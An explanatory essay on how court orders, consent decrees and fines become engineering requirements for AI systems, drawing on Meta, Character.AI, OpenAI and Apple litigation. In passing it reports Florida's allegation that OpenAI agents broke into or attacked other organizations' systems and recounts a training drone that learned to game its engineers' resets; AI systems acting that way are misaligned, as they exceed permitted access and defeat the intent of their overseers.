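# How Legal Remedies Change the Engineering of AI Systems

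## From a legal remedy to an engineering requirement

A legal remedy is what a court, a regulator or a contract imposes after a wrong, or as a condition of doing business. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) explains that the law of remedies determines what the winner of a dispute gets, while other parts of the law determine who wins. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system has hurt someone or broken a rule, the remedy may be a sum of money, an order to change the product, a suspended licence or a more expensive insurance policy. Each of these reaches the company as a document. To change the software, people inside the company have to read the document, decide what it requires of the system, build something and show that it works, and the requirement can shrink at each step.

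Courts were hearing AI cases before legislatures had written much law about AI. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) argues that lawsuits against AI companies already regulate the technology, and that the types of remedy available can enable or block later regulation. If so, the wording of a remedy deserves as much attention as the verdict.

### The remedies

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A consent order is an enforceable order whose terms the defendant agreed to in a settlement. The two sides draft it and ask a judge to enter it, as Meta and a group of American states did on 26 August 2026 with their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) in litigation over teenagers and social media. Once the judge signs it, a court can enforce it. Disobeying a court order is contempt, which the court can punish. An order to destroy a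 model built with unlawfully obtained data, known as a model deletion order or algorithmic disgorgement, can be either an injunction or a consent order.

Damages are money paid to the person harmed, through a judgment or a settlement. A fine, or civil penalty, goes to the state, and its size often depends on how the court counts violations. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta, which at $5,000 each made a penalty of $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). A court sanction punishes misconduct in litigation, such as filing citations that a chatbot invented.

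A permit suspension temporarily removes official permission to operate or sell. It often ends in a conditional return, which lets the company resume once it has proven a specified fix. A recall obliges a manufacturer to repair, replace or take back products that customers already have. An insurance condition is a safeguard the insured must have to get cover, keep it or pay less for it. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

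The table follows American practice in outline; details vary by statute and country.

| Remedy | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court | The defendant, its officers and staff, and others who knowingly act with them | Contempt: mounting fines until the company complies, rarely jail for an individual |
| Consent order | A court or agency, on terms the defendant accepted | The company that agreed, its officers and staff | Contempt, or civil penalties if an agency issued the order |
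| Damages | A court, or the parties by settlement | The party that owes the money | Seizure of assets |
| Fine | A court or regulator | The company, sometimes an individual | Debt collection by the state, further penalties |
| Court sanction | The judge hearing the case | The lawyer or litigant | Contempt, a lost claim, professional discipline |
| Permit suspension | The regulator that granted the permit | The permit holder | Penalties for operating without permission |
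| Recall | A safety regulator, or the manufacturer unprompted | The manufacturer | Penalties and a suit to compel the recall |
| Insurance condition | An insurer, by contract | The insured | No cover, a higher premium or an unpaid claim |

One lawsuit can seek several of these remedies at once. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI, a company whose users converse with AI characters, alleging that its chatbots encourage self-harm and draw children into sexual conversations. Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. California's law on companion chatbots also lets an injured person seek an injunction, damages of at least $1,000 per violation and legal fees, according to a California Assembly bill analysis. A settlement,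 however, can end a case without revealing whether the product must change. Also in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI had agreed in principle to settle claims by families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. The companies disclosed no terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability.

### One order inside a company

Suppose a judge orders a chatbot company to "prevent its chatbot from giving advice about self-harm to users under 18". The Kentucky complaint shows that the problem is real, but this case and the numbers that follow are invented.

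Lawyers first have to decide what the order covers. "Users under 18" could mean users who gave a true birth date, users whom age-estimation software flags, or everyone whose age the company cannot confirm. "Advice" certainly covers methods, but it may or may not cover a scene in a short story, a fact about medicine doses, or a tip on hiding scars from a parent. The order might apply only to the company's own app, or also to other businesses' products that use the same chatbot. Counsel has reason to read the order broadly, because reading it too narrowly could put the company in contempt of court. The product team will press for a narrow reading, because each extra case adds to its work.

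The company may also lack the means to comply. Lemley and Casey point out that the party before the court often owns a system but lacks the skill or even the legal right to modify its algorithm. The court may be able to do no more than make the owner ask its supplier for a change or take the system off the market. A chatbot company that rents its model from a larger laboratory can rewrite the instructions and put filters around the model, but it probably cannot retrain it.

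A careful company might turn this into a written requirement like the following. On any account not confirmed to belong to an adult, the chatbot must give no method, encouragement or help with concealment in 3,000 test conversations of at least thirty turns each. Clinicians have written the conversations and will score them. The company must meet the requirement by 1 March, and it may not release any later version of the model until that version passes too.

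The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. If the chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of such conversations, the chance of seeing *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 conversations. A clean run of that length therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand on conversations like the tested ones. A service that holds 100,000 such conversations a month could pass this test and still fail nearly a hundred times a month. No finite test can show that the chatbot will never fail, so counsel would do better to ask the judge before the deadline, rather than after an incident, whether an order to "prevent" failures allows rare ones.

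To make the change, the engineers might train the model on better replies, add a second program that screens each draft answer, or send risky conversations to a crisis-line message. Each of these can overcorrect. A filter that blocks every mention of self-harm, for example, also blocks a fifteen-year-old who is asking for help. Lemley and Casey make the general point that an injunction in effect attaches an infinite penalty to the forbidden outcome, so a self-driving car ordered never to hit a pedestrian might avoid city streets and crowd the freeways. The requirement therefore needs a second measure, perhaps the share of test conversations in which a distressed child gets crisis information and a reply that invites an answer.

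Proof of compliance comes last, and could consist of a dated test report for a named version of the model, a sample of real conversations with names removed, and a sworn statement from a company officer. The proof would be much stronger if an outside assessor also tested the chatbot with conversations its engineers had not seen, because engineers can tune a chatbot, knowingly or not, to the questions they already have. Companies also need new proof whenever they replace a model, which they do often, because engineers have to rebuild and retest any safeguard they trained into the old version.

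### Reasonable care and a dated test

The judge could instead have ordered the company to take reasonable care to protect minors. Its engineers would then have to review hazards, compare their practices with competitors', set up a way to handle complaints, and record their decisions and reasons. None of these tasks has a defined end. A judge or jury would decide whether the care had been enough, most likely after a child had come to harm. Meanwhile, the tasks would compete for staff with features that have launch dates, and the written record would be the easiest to complete.

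The requirement "Pass this test by 1 March" leads to a different list of tasks: commissioning the test conversations, agreeing on the scoring, measuring the current model, fixing it, rerunning the test, and blocking the release if the model fails. A manager can budget for these tasks, and an outsider can check them.

The vaguer wording still has advantages. It covers hazards that nobody thought to test, such as those of a voice feature the company launches in April, and it can tighten without a new order. Lemley and Casey give the example of antilock brakes, which were once a novelty but are now so common that a carmaker who left them out would probably face liability. They add that such a standard can also loosen if enough people adopt a careless practice. For machines, they suggest basing liability on how safe a system is compared with others of its type, and say regulators might even shut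 down the worst tenth of a category each year. Like the dated test, this approach uses a number, but the level of safety it requires changes with the industry.

Actual orders often fall between the two wordings. In a decree of August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors (New Mexico Courts, 2026). The decree requires a result but sets no test for whether Meta has achieved it. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) noted that Meta had no deadline for introducing the safeguards.

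### Four properties, five responses

A company's response depends largely on four properties of the remedy. Specificity is how precisely the text states what the system must do and how that is measured. Verification is who checks compliance, which could be the company, the opposing party, a regulator, an independent assessor or nobody. Duration is how long the duty lasts, which matters more for software than for a bridge because the software may have changed substantially within a year. The cost of avoidance is what the company would spend or lose by getting around the remedy without fixing the problem. For example, closing teenagers' accounts would cost a chatbot company little if it has few teenage customers, but could put it out of business if it depends on them.

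The company can respond in five ways. A redesign changes the model or product to make harm less likely or less severe, as with the retrained and retested chatbot. A restriction keeps the product but closes it to some users, places or uses, for example by excluding everyone under 18. A disclaimer leaves the system's behaviour unchanged but adds a warning or contract term, such as a line under the chat window telling users not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice. Withdrawal takes the product or feature off the market. Meta warned in court that it might pull Facebook and Instagram out of New Mexico if the judge ordered sweeping changes, according to AI Law Wiki's *New Mexico v Meta Shutdown Threat 2026* (2026). Finally, the company can pay the damages or fine as a cost of business and carry on.

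These answers differ in whom they protect and for how long, which makes them hard to rank. A restriction that works protects children completely from that product, but it does nothing for a vulnerable nineteen-year-old and may send the children to a worse chatbot. A redesign helps everyone who uses the system, but only for as long as it lasts. A durable change is a redesign that outlasts the legal pressure and whose effect an outsider can test. A screening program that the company drops when the order expires is not durable, however well it worked. Nor is one that the company keeps for ten years but lets nobody measure, because outsiders have only the company's word that it does anything.

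### Ordering conduct and pricing it

The choice between a court order and a required payment is much older than AI. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) starts from the entitlement, the law's decision about which of two conflicting interests prevails, such as one neighbour's wish to make noise or the other's wish for silence. The law must then choose how to protect the winner. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value that a court or other official body sets. An inalienability rule forbids its sale even between willing parties.

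An injunction works like a property rule, and damages work like a liability rule. Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a blog post on Calabresi and Melamed's article, gives the usual guide to choosing: injunctions suit cases where value is hard to fix in advance and bargaining is easy, and liability rules suit cases where value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. The chatbot case fits neither description, because nobody can put a convincing price on a child's life, which favours an injunction, but no company can negotiate with millions of families, which favours damages. Inalienability, the third rule, fits better. Calabresi and Melamed mention that the law may void a sale when the owner is drunk or incompetent, and a child who clicks "I accept" is in a similar position. If the child's protection is inalienable, no contract term can remove it, including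 a disclaimer.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay after an accident with setting safety rules before one. The choice depends on whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether it might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. In the chatbot case, the company has the conversation logs and the regulator does not, which favors liability. But a young company may be unable to pay for the full harm, and parents who never see the conversation may never sue, so the threat of damages gives engineers a weaker incentive to prevent harm. Administrative costs could favor either system. In Shavell's formal version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), regulation misses the right level of care because the regulator lacks perfect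 information, and liability misses it because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. Neither is always better, and using both is generally an advantage, which gives some support to suits like Kentucky's that ask for both an order and money.

This theory assumes someone who can understand an order or fear having to pay damages. Lemley and Casey ask what happens when a machine must change its behaviour instead. Damages deter a machine only if somebody includes their cost in what it optimizes. A machine may also follow orders too literally. A driver who is told not to cross the double yellow line knows to cross it to avoid a child, but a program needs that exception in writing, along with one for adults and a rule for animals such as squirrels. Their opening story concerns a drone in training to fly toward the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, the engineers switched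 it off and carried it back in, so it learned to leave the circle.

Turning a court order into code is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019, because the chatbots of 2026 take instructions in ordinary language and usually supply the obvious exceptions themselves. Reliability is now the harder problem. Lemley and Casey thought one attraction of enjoining a machine was that it would almost certainly obey once someone had written the code, but they doubted this would hold for systems that learn. Those doubts apply to a chatbot, which can follow an instruction in a thousand conversations and break it in the next.

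Lemley and Casey's practical advice holds up better. They suggest that courts should order a result, leave the code to the company, and allow time to develop and test a solution, because code written quickly is often bad. The federal rule on injunctions complicates this. An American judge cannot simply tell a defendant to obey the law; the order must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do. For a self-driving car, Lemley and Casey imagine an order to stop whenever the likelihood that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent. An engineer could implement that the same week, but the threshold might still be wrong. As a precedent, they cite judges who tried to reform prisons and school districts. Those judges began with general orders, found that they did not work, wrote more and more specific ones, and appointed special masters, court officials who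 supervised the institutions from day to day.

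## Court decrees that prescribe safeguards

The requirement of reasonable detail comes from Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs injunctions in American federal courts. The judge must also give reasons and describe the required conduct fully in the order itself, without referring to the complaint or another document. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court explained that the rule requires this detail because courts can punish people who disobey an injunction, and nobody should face punishment under an order too vague to understand. A vague order is also hard to appeal, since the higher court cannot tell what it is reviewing. State courts follow their own rules, many of which resemble the federal one.

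### An order to be reasonable

An employee in the billing department of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with personal information on about 9,300 people. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices, ordered LabMD to create a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information. LabMD appealed, and in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was illegal, but they objected that the order did not tell the company to stop any particular act and instead held its whole security program to an indefinite standard.

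The opinion describes what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce such an order. The agency complains that LabMD lacks some safeguard, and its expert testifies that any reasonable program would include it. LabMD's expert disagrees. The order does not mention the safeguard, so the judge cannot find a violation without first adding it to the order. The FTC then complains about another safeguard, and before long the judge is managing LabMD's business. Rule 65(d) applies to courts rather than agencies, but the Eleventh Circuit wanted similar precision from the FTC because violating either a court order or an FTC order brings penalties.

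FTC orders from 2019 onwards still require a comprehensive security program, but they also list things it must contain, such as yearly staff training, access controls, monitoring for security incidents, a system for installing software patches, and encryption. Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the change in a January 2020 blog post. Several of the orders set a timetable for testing, with a vulnerability scan every four months and a simulated attack every year. An outside assessor must review the program and cite evidence for the assessment's conclusions, and a senior officer must certify compliance annually.

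A list like this can go out of date, and a company can comply with every item and still lose its customers' data. But a judge can compare the list with the facts. The general duty above the list covers hazards the list misses, but it is probably as hard to enforce as it was against LabMD.

### New Mexico's decree against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then tried the state's other claim, that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. His decision of 6 August, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026), relies on an analogy from Meta's lawyers, who argued that a court can order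 a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the harm, but should not close the factory or obstruct production. Biedscheid agreed, and treated the platforms as the factory, the content on them as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

The jury was instructed to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been, and it based its $375 million penalty on that number. Biedscheid then added a $567 million abatement fund to undo the harm, which PBS News called a fine. The decree allots $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening, and the rest to prevention, referrals and administration, and does not require any of the fund to be spent on Meta's software. The state had wanted a fifteen-year plan, but Biedscheid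 allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies share the blame.

Both sums are far smaller than the judgment in a separate New Mexico case over what Facebook told users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, which came to about $219 billion at the maximum of $5,000 each. In October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 a violation, and the total grows by 15 percent a year (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

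Some of the orders about Meta's conduct require it to build or keep a specific feature, some require a result, and some require only an effort. Meta's six-monthly reports cover all of these orders, so the last column of the table lists any further outside check.

| Measure | What it names | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Improve age estimation and try, within two years, to build a model that predicts which users are under 13 | An effort | None |
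| Request proof of age from accounts predicted to be under 13, and mark them for deletion after 30 days without it | A feature | None, though users can appeal to Meta |
| Never recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult, or let such an adult message a minor | A result | None appointed, but anyone could try it with test accounts |
| Stop most notifications to minors at night and in school hours, and hide "like" counts by default | A feature | None appointed, but teenagers and parents can see for themselves |
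| Cap minors at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | A feature with a number | None |
| Prevent romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors | A result, with no test | None |
| Have a person review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours | A feature with a number | None |
| Raise the detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5 percent | A result with a number | Meta sends its own figures to the state and a national child protection centre |
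| Show regular screens linking to safety information | A feature | The state reviews and approves them |
| Keep data open to researchers | A feature | University review boards, not Meta, decide who qualifies |

### Children's privacy law and age checks

Most of these measures depend on knowing who is a child. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but he described the age measures he ordered as "far from ideal or sufficient". The main obstacle was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which forbids websites to knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 unless they meet certain conditions, including notifying a parent and getting consent. The FTC's rule under the act defines collection to include asking a child for personal data and passively tracking a child online. A platform may therefore break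 the law by asking a twelve-year-old for proof of age or by tracking the child's behaviour to estimate their age.

Early in 2026 the FTC announced that it would not, in certain cases, enforce COPPA against companies that collect data to determine a user's age. Biedscheid thought this changed little, because the rule still stood and the agency could reverse its policy. He concluded that he could not order Meta to request children's personal data or track them, even to check their age. Meta estimates ages with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort users into groups. COPPA also restricts the data this classifier would need to learn to recognize an eleven-year-old. Users near 18 are easier to classify because they often have a driving licence or a history of purchases.

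Biedscheid also had authority only over Meta. He expected strict age checks on Facebook and Instagram to send children to other platforms, and he could not order phone companies or app stores to share their age data. He considered some of the state's ideas unworkable, such as requiring young users to get identification or prove their age to a judge. He adopted Meta's proposal instead.

That proposal contains some definite steps, but Meta must request proof of age only for accounts that its systems know or predict to be under 13. A weak classifier flags fewer children and so leaves Meta with less to do, and the clause on improving the classifier requires only that Meta make efforts. The judge's view was that he could not order Meta to request children's data, and it is unclear how that fits with requesting proof from an account that probably belongs to an eleven-year-old. The decree also doesn't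 specify what kind of proof is acceptable.

### Limits, chatbots and a 5 percent target

The 90-hour cap comes to three hours a day in a 30-day month. According to trial evidence, the top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours a month. The cap therefore limits the heaviest users and may not affect ordinary daily use. Engineers can implement it by adding up minutes and locking the account, but it would not apply to a teenager who passes as an adult.

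Biedscheid ordered no changes to autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, although he agreed with the state that they contribute to addictive use. These features determine how other people's posts reach a user, so he thought restricting them would raise problems under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, a statute that shields websites from liability for what others post. He also feared that restrictions would damage Meta while its rivals kept the same features. He rejected the state's proposed changes to the algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", a complaint similar to the Eleventh Circuit's about the FTC.

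His own chatbot clause, which sets no test, is open to a similar criticism. Its second half requires Meta to prevent adults from interacting with a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a sexualized or romantic interaction with someone under 18. Read literally, "discusses" would stop a survivor of childhood abuse from talking to the chatbot about it, or a parent from asking for advice about a fifteen-year-old's first boyfriend. Unless the court clarified the word, a company worried about contempt might block all of these conversations along with the simulated ones.

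The decree falls furthest short of the state's request on the detection of child sexual abuse material. New Mexico asked for a 99 percent detection rate. The decree instead requires Meta to report its current rate for new material within 30 days and improve on it by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years. Companies can find known images by matching them against a database, but they need a classifier to recognize new ones that nobody has catalogued.

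If Meta now detects 60 percent of new material, a 5 percent improvement could mean detecting 63 percent, a relative increase, or 65 percent, an increase in percentage points. Either way, more than a third would still go undetected, whereas the state's target would have allowed one item in a hundred. If Meta already detects 96 percent, both readings would require a rate above 100 percent. The rate is also hard to calculate, because Meta has to estimate how much it missed. The decree does not prescribe a method for this, and a low baseline would make the target easier to reach.

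### Who checks, and for how long

The state also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused, returning to the factory comparison. A factory monitor measures pollutants and reports whether they are within satisfactory levels, but the state's monitor would have chosen the pollutants, set the levels and perhaps told the factory to make something else. Under the decree, Meta files a public report with the court by 30 June and 31 December each year. The state's Department of Justice can assign compliance reviews to any body it chooses, and can go back to court if Meta falls short. The judge also kept the option of appointing a monitor for a single term of the decree if the parties keep fighting over it.

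Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, an advocacy group, told PBS News that there would now be someone official "checking the homework of these companies". But unless the state pays someone to test the platforms, the court will have only Meta's own account of whether it follows the clauses that outsiders cannot check, such as those on age estimation.

The duties last five years. During that time Meta may not weaken the minimum protections without the state's written agreement or a court order, but nothing in the decree preserves them afterwards. Meta has said it will appeal, and the five-year period stops running during an appeal if the company posts a supersedeas bond, which guarantees the judgment if the appeal fails. The wording leaves room for argument over whether the duties continue during the appeal. If they do, an appeal makes them last longer, but Meta could argue that they pause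 too, and New Mexico's teenagers might then wait years for the safeguards.

### The judge as product manager

Mike Masnick criticized the decree in a post on the technology blog Techdirt headlined "New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager". He agrees that Meta puts profit above safety but objects to judges and juries deciding how apps should work. He argues that they have no expertise in such products or in the trade-offs involved in keeping users safe.

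The decree's treatment of encryption is an example of such a compromise. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, which protects private conversations but also hides abuse. Meta had already stopped offering it on Instagram, and the decree requires Meta to keep it off for the full period. Biedscheid declined to prohibit it on Facebook, which few New Mexico adolescents use, and left WhatsApp out of the decree's main measures. This was a considered decision for 2026, but if a safer form of encryption appears in 2028, Meta will need permission to use it on Instagram in New Mexico.

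The objection is weaker against the rest of the decree. Masnick concedes that Meta suggested many of the changes and had already made some. Biedscheid refused the requests that would have involved the most design work, and he left most of the code to the company, as Lemley and Casey recommend. When a company knows that its product harms children and no legislature has acted, someone also has to decide what to do. Biedscheid repeatedly wrote that legislatures and regulators should handle age checks and endless scrolling, partly because they could bind the whole industry.

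The drawback of his restraint is that a decree drawn largely from the defendant's proposals mostly requires what the defendant was already prepared to do. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told PBS News that the features the judge left alone have been very important in teenagers' problematic use of social media, though she welcomed the rule on like counts and the barriers between children and strangers. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said that the evidence against each feature alone will be weaker because the combination makes the difference. If she is right, an order that changes features one at a time may do less good than its length suggests.

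### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

A precise order can also fail because of its precision. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Apple over the App Store, where Apple takes up to 30 percent of what customers spend inside apps. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including buttons or links that direct customers to other ways to pay. The order named a feature, and anyone with a phone could check for it.

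When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but restricted how they could look and where they could appear, and showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app. The order did not mention a commission on outside purchases, but Apple charged developers 27 percent of whatever a customer bought within seven days of following a link. Since developers also had to pay a card processor, a link saved them little or nothing. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

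In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but rejected the total ban on commissions. Apple has asked the Supreme Court whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction rather than its words, and the question is still pending.

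Apple's side of the argument draws on the concern for fairness behind Rule 65(d). A defendant cannot rely on the text of an order if a judge can punish conduct that the order does not mention. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court said that civil contempt is inappropriate where there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the conduct was wrongful. On the other side, no drafter can foresee every way around an order, and a well-funded defendant has years to look for one.

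The answer will affect anyone who writes orders about software. New Mexico's decree requires Meta to hide "like" counts from minors. If Meta replaced them with a badge for popular posts, it would comply with the wording but restore much of the pressure. (A New Mexico court applies its own state's law of contempt, but a Supreme Court ruling would probably influence it.) If courts can enforce only the wording, drafters will need to list more forbidden substitutes or require a measured result instead of naming a feature. A company could still look for loopholes, but only in how the result is measured.

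### An order to build a replacement

Idaho's Medicaid program sets individual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many of these budgets fell, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula behind them, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action brought by the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula and, in 2016, held that it was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process. The state had discarded most of its historical records because they contained errors and built the formula on the rest.

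The people who sued Idaho won a settlement, approved by the court in 2017, in which the state agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets. Years later, it had still not fully replaced the old one. An early injunction had meanwhile barred the state from cutting people's budgets without proper notice. A court can check within days whether a state has stopped doing something, but a new formula requires new assessments of thousands of people, reliable data, money from the legislature and agreement on what a fair budget is, and each of these can justify another delay. The injunction still helped the people who sued, because protection from cuts mattered more to them in the short run than better statistics. But it may also have made replacing the formula less urgent.

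The engineering in Idaho was modest by the standards of 2026, and modern AI tools would speed up the statistical part. They would help much less with agreement and funding. An order to build therefore needs intermediate deadlines and a consequence for missing them, such as a default budget that costs the state more the longer the work takes.

### Requests to stop AI development

Florida made the most ambitious request when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The case went to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court in September. Mealey's' *Judge Sends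 Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that the judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims, even those based on a violation of federal law.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The motion asks that OpenAI stop developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Florida also wants minors in the state kept off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists further requests, including no data collection from children under 13 without parental consent, no misrepresentation of ChatGPT's safety, and limits on human-like behavior such as using the first person and prolonging conversations. As evidence of danger, Florida cites incidents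 in which OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked other organizations' systems. It also points out that OpenAI has publicly endorsed restraint, saying in the motion that "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

Florida's procedural rule, like the federal one, requires reasonable detail in an injunction. The request about the first person would easily meet that standard, since a program can count how often a chatbot writes "I". The request about guardrails leaves out nearly everything an engineer would need to know, including which third party approves them, against what standard, and whether updating an existing model counts as developing a new one. Similar doubts about scope helped defeat music publishers' request for an early injunction in *Concord v. Anthropic* in 2025. A court could fix the clause by naming an assessor and a set of tests, but in an emergency hearing it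 would have little time to choose them. Keeping minors off ChatGPT would raise the age-checking problem that Biedscheid could not solve.

No court was reported to have granted Florida's motion by early December 2026. A much narrower request had succeeded in April, when a woman told a San Francisco court that a former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to hand over the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had suspended the account before she sued, so the first requirement only kept that suspension in place. The order's terms were clear, but it covered one account and did not change the model.

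In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen went further than Florida and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced systems under California's unfair business practices laws, citing warnings by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. Suing five companies partly answers the worry, which shaped the New Mexico decree, that an order against one firm helps its competitors. The plaintiffs would still have to define "most advanced" in terms that an engineer could apply to a particular training run. A limit on computing power would be easy to check, but developers could get around it with more efficient methods. A limit on measured abilities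 would target the danger more directly, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of its training is done.

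## A consent order with a numerical target: Meta's housing ads

New Mexico's decree set Meta a 5 percent target but did not specify how to calculate the rate. An earlier consent order, which settled a federal lawsuit over housing ads in 2022, led to a formula, a schedule of targets and an outside firm that checked the results every four months. To meet the targets, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, software that changed how housing ads competed for space on its platforms.

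### The alleged fault

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing, including housing ads, on grounds such as race, sex, religion and disability. The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook, now Meta, in August 2018. The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day, which a judge approved on 27 June. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case.

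Two steps decide who sees an ad. The advertiser first chooses an audience, such as adults within 15 miles of a block of flats. Meta then runs an auction each time one of those people is about to reach an ad slot. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the ad with the highest total value wins:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the lawsuit alleged that these predictions relied partly on sex and race, so the people who saw a housing ad differed from the people eligible to see it. Meta's paper adds that such a gap can appear without any sensitive input, because people's interests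 differ and other ads compete for the same slots.

A 2019 settlement with civil rights groups had concentrated on inputs. Meta removed targeting options linked to protected groups and rebuilt a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's customers, so that it no longer considered age, gender or ZIP code. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside audit that found demographic bias in the rebuilt tool too. The 2022 settlement made Meta retire the tool for housing ads and regulated the outcome, the mix of people who see each ad.

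### An agreement that depended on a number

The settlement gave the two sides until 16 December 2022 to agree on the targets. It would run for four years if they agreed, but otherwise it would lapse at the end of the year and the lawsuit could resume. In the meantime, Meta had to report to the government every month on how the new system was performing in tests. After a short extension, the parties told the judge on 9 January 2023 that they had agreed.

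This sequence avoided the problem with Lemley and Casey's imagined order to a self-driving car, where a judge picks a threshold before anyone knows whether it is right. The final numbers were also precise enough to meet the rule that orders be specific. The drawback is that the government relied largely on evidence from Meta when negotiating over what the system could achieve.

The targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The act also protects religion, disability and families with children, but the system did not measure these.

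### Measuring one ad

The settlement defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past thirty days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. For each ad, Meta drew daily samples from this audience, aiming for 5,000 users per sample in 2023 and 6,000 in 2024.

Users report their own sex in their profiles, but Meta holds no record of their race. It therefore estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and ZIP code with census statistics. Suppose that 50 percent of people with a certain surname are Black, 40 percent are White and 10 percent belong to other groups. Suppose also that one of them lives in a ZIP code that is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans, 0.5 in every 10,000 White Americans and 1 in every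 10,000 of the others. Multiplying each surname share by the matching ZIP code figure gives 100, 20 and 10, so the probability that the person is Black is 100 out of 130, or 77 percent. Meta assigned a person to a group if the probability reached 50 percent. The method will probably misclassify a Black user who lives in a mostly White suburb and has a surname common mainly among White people.

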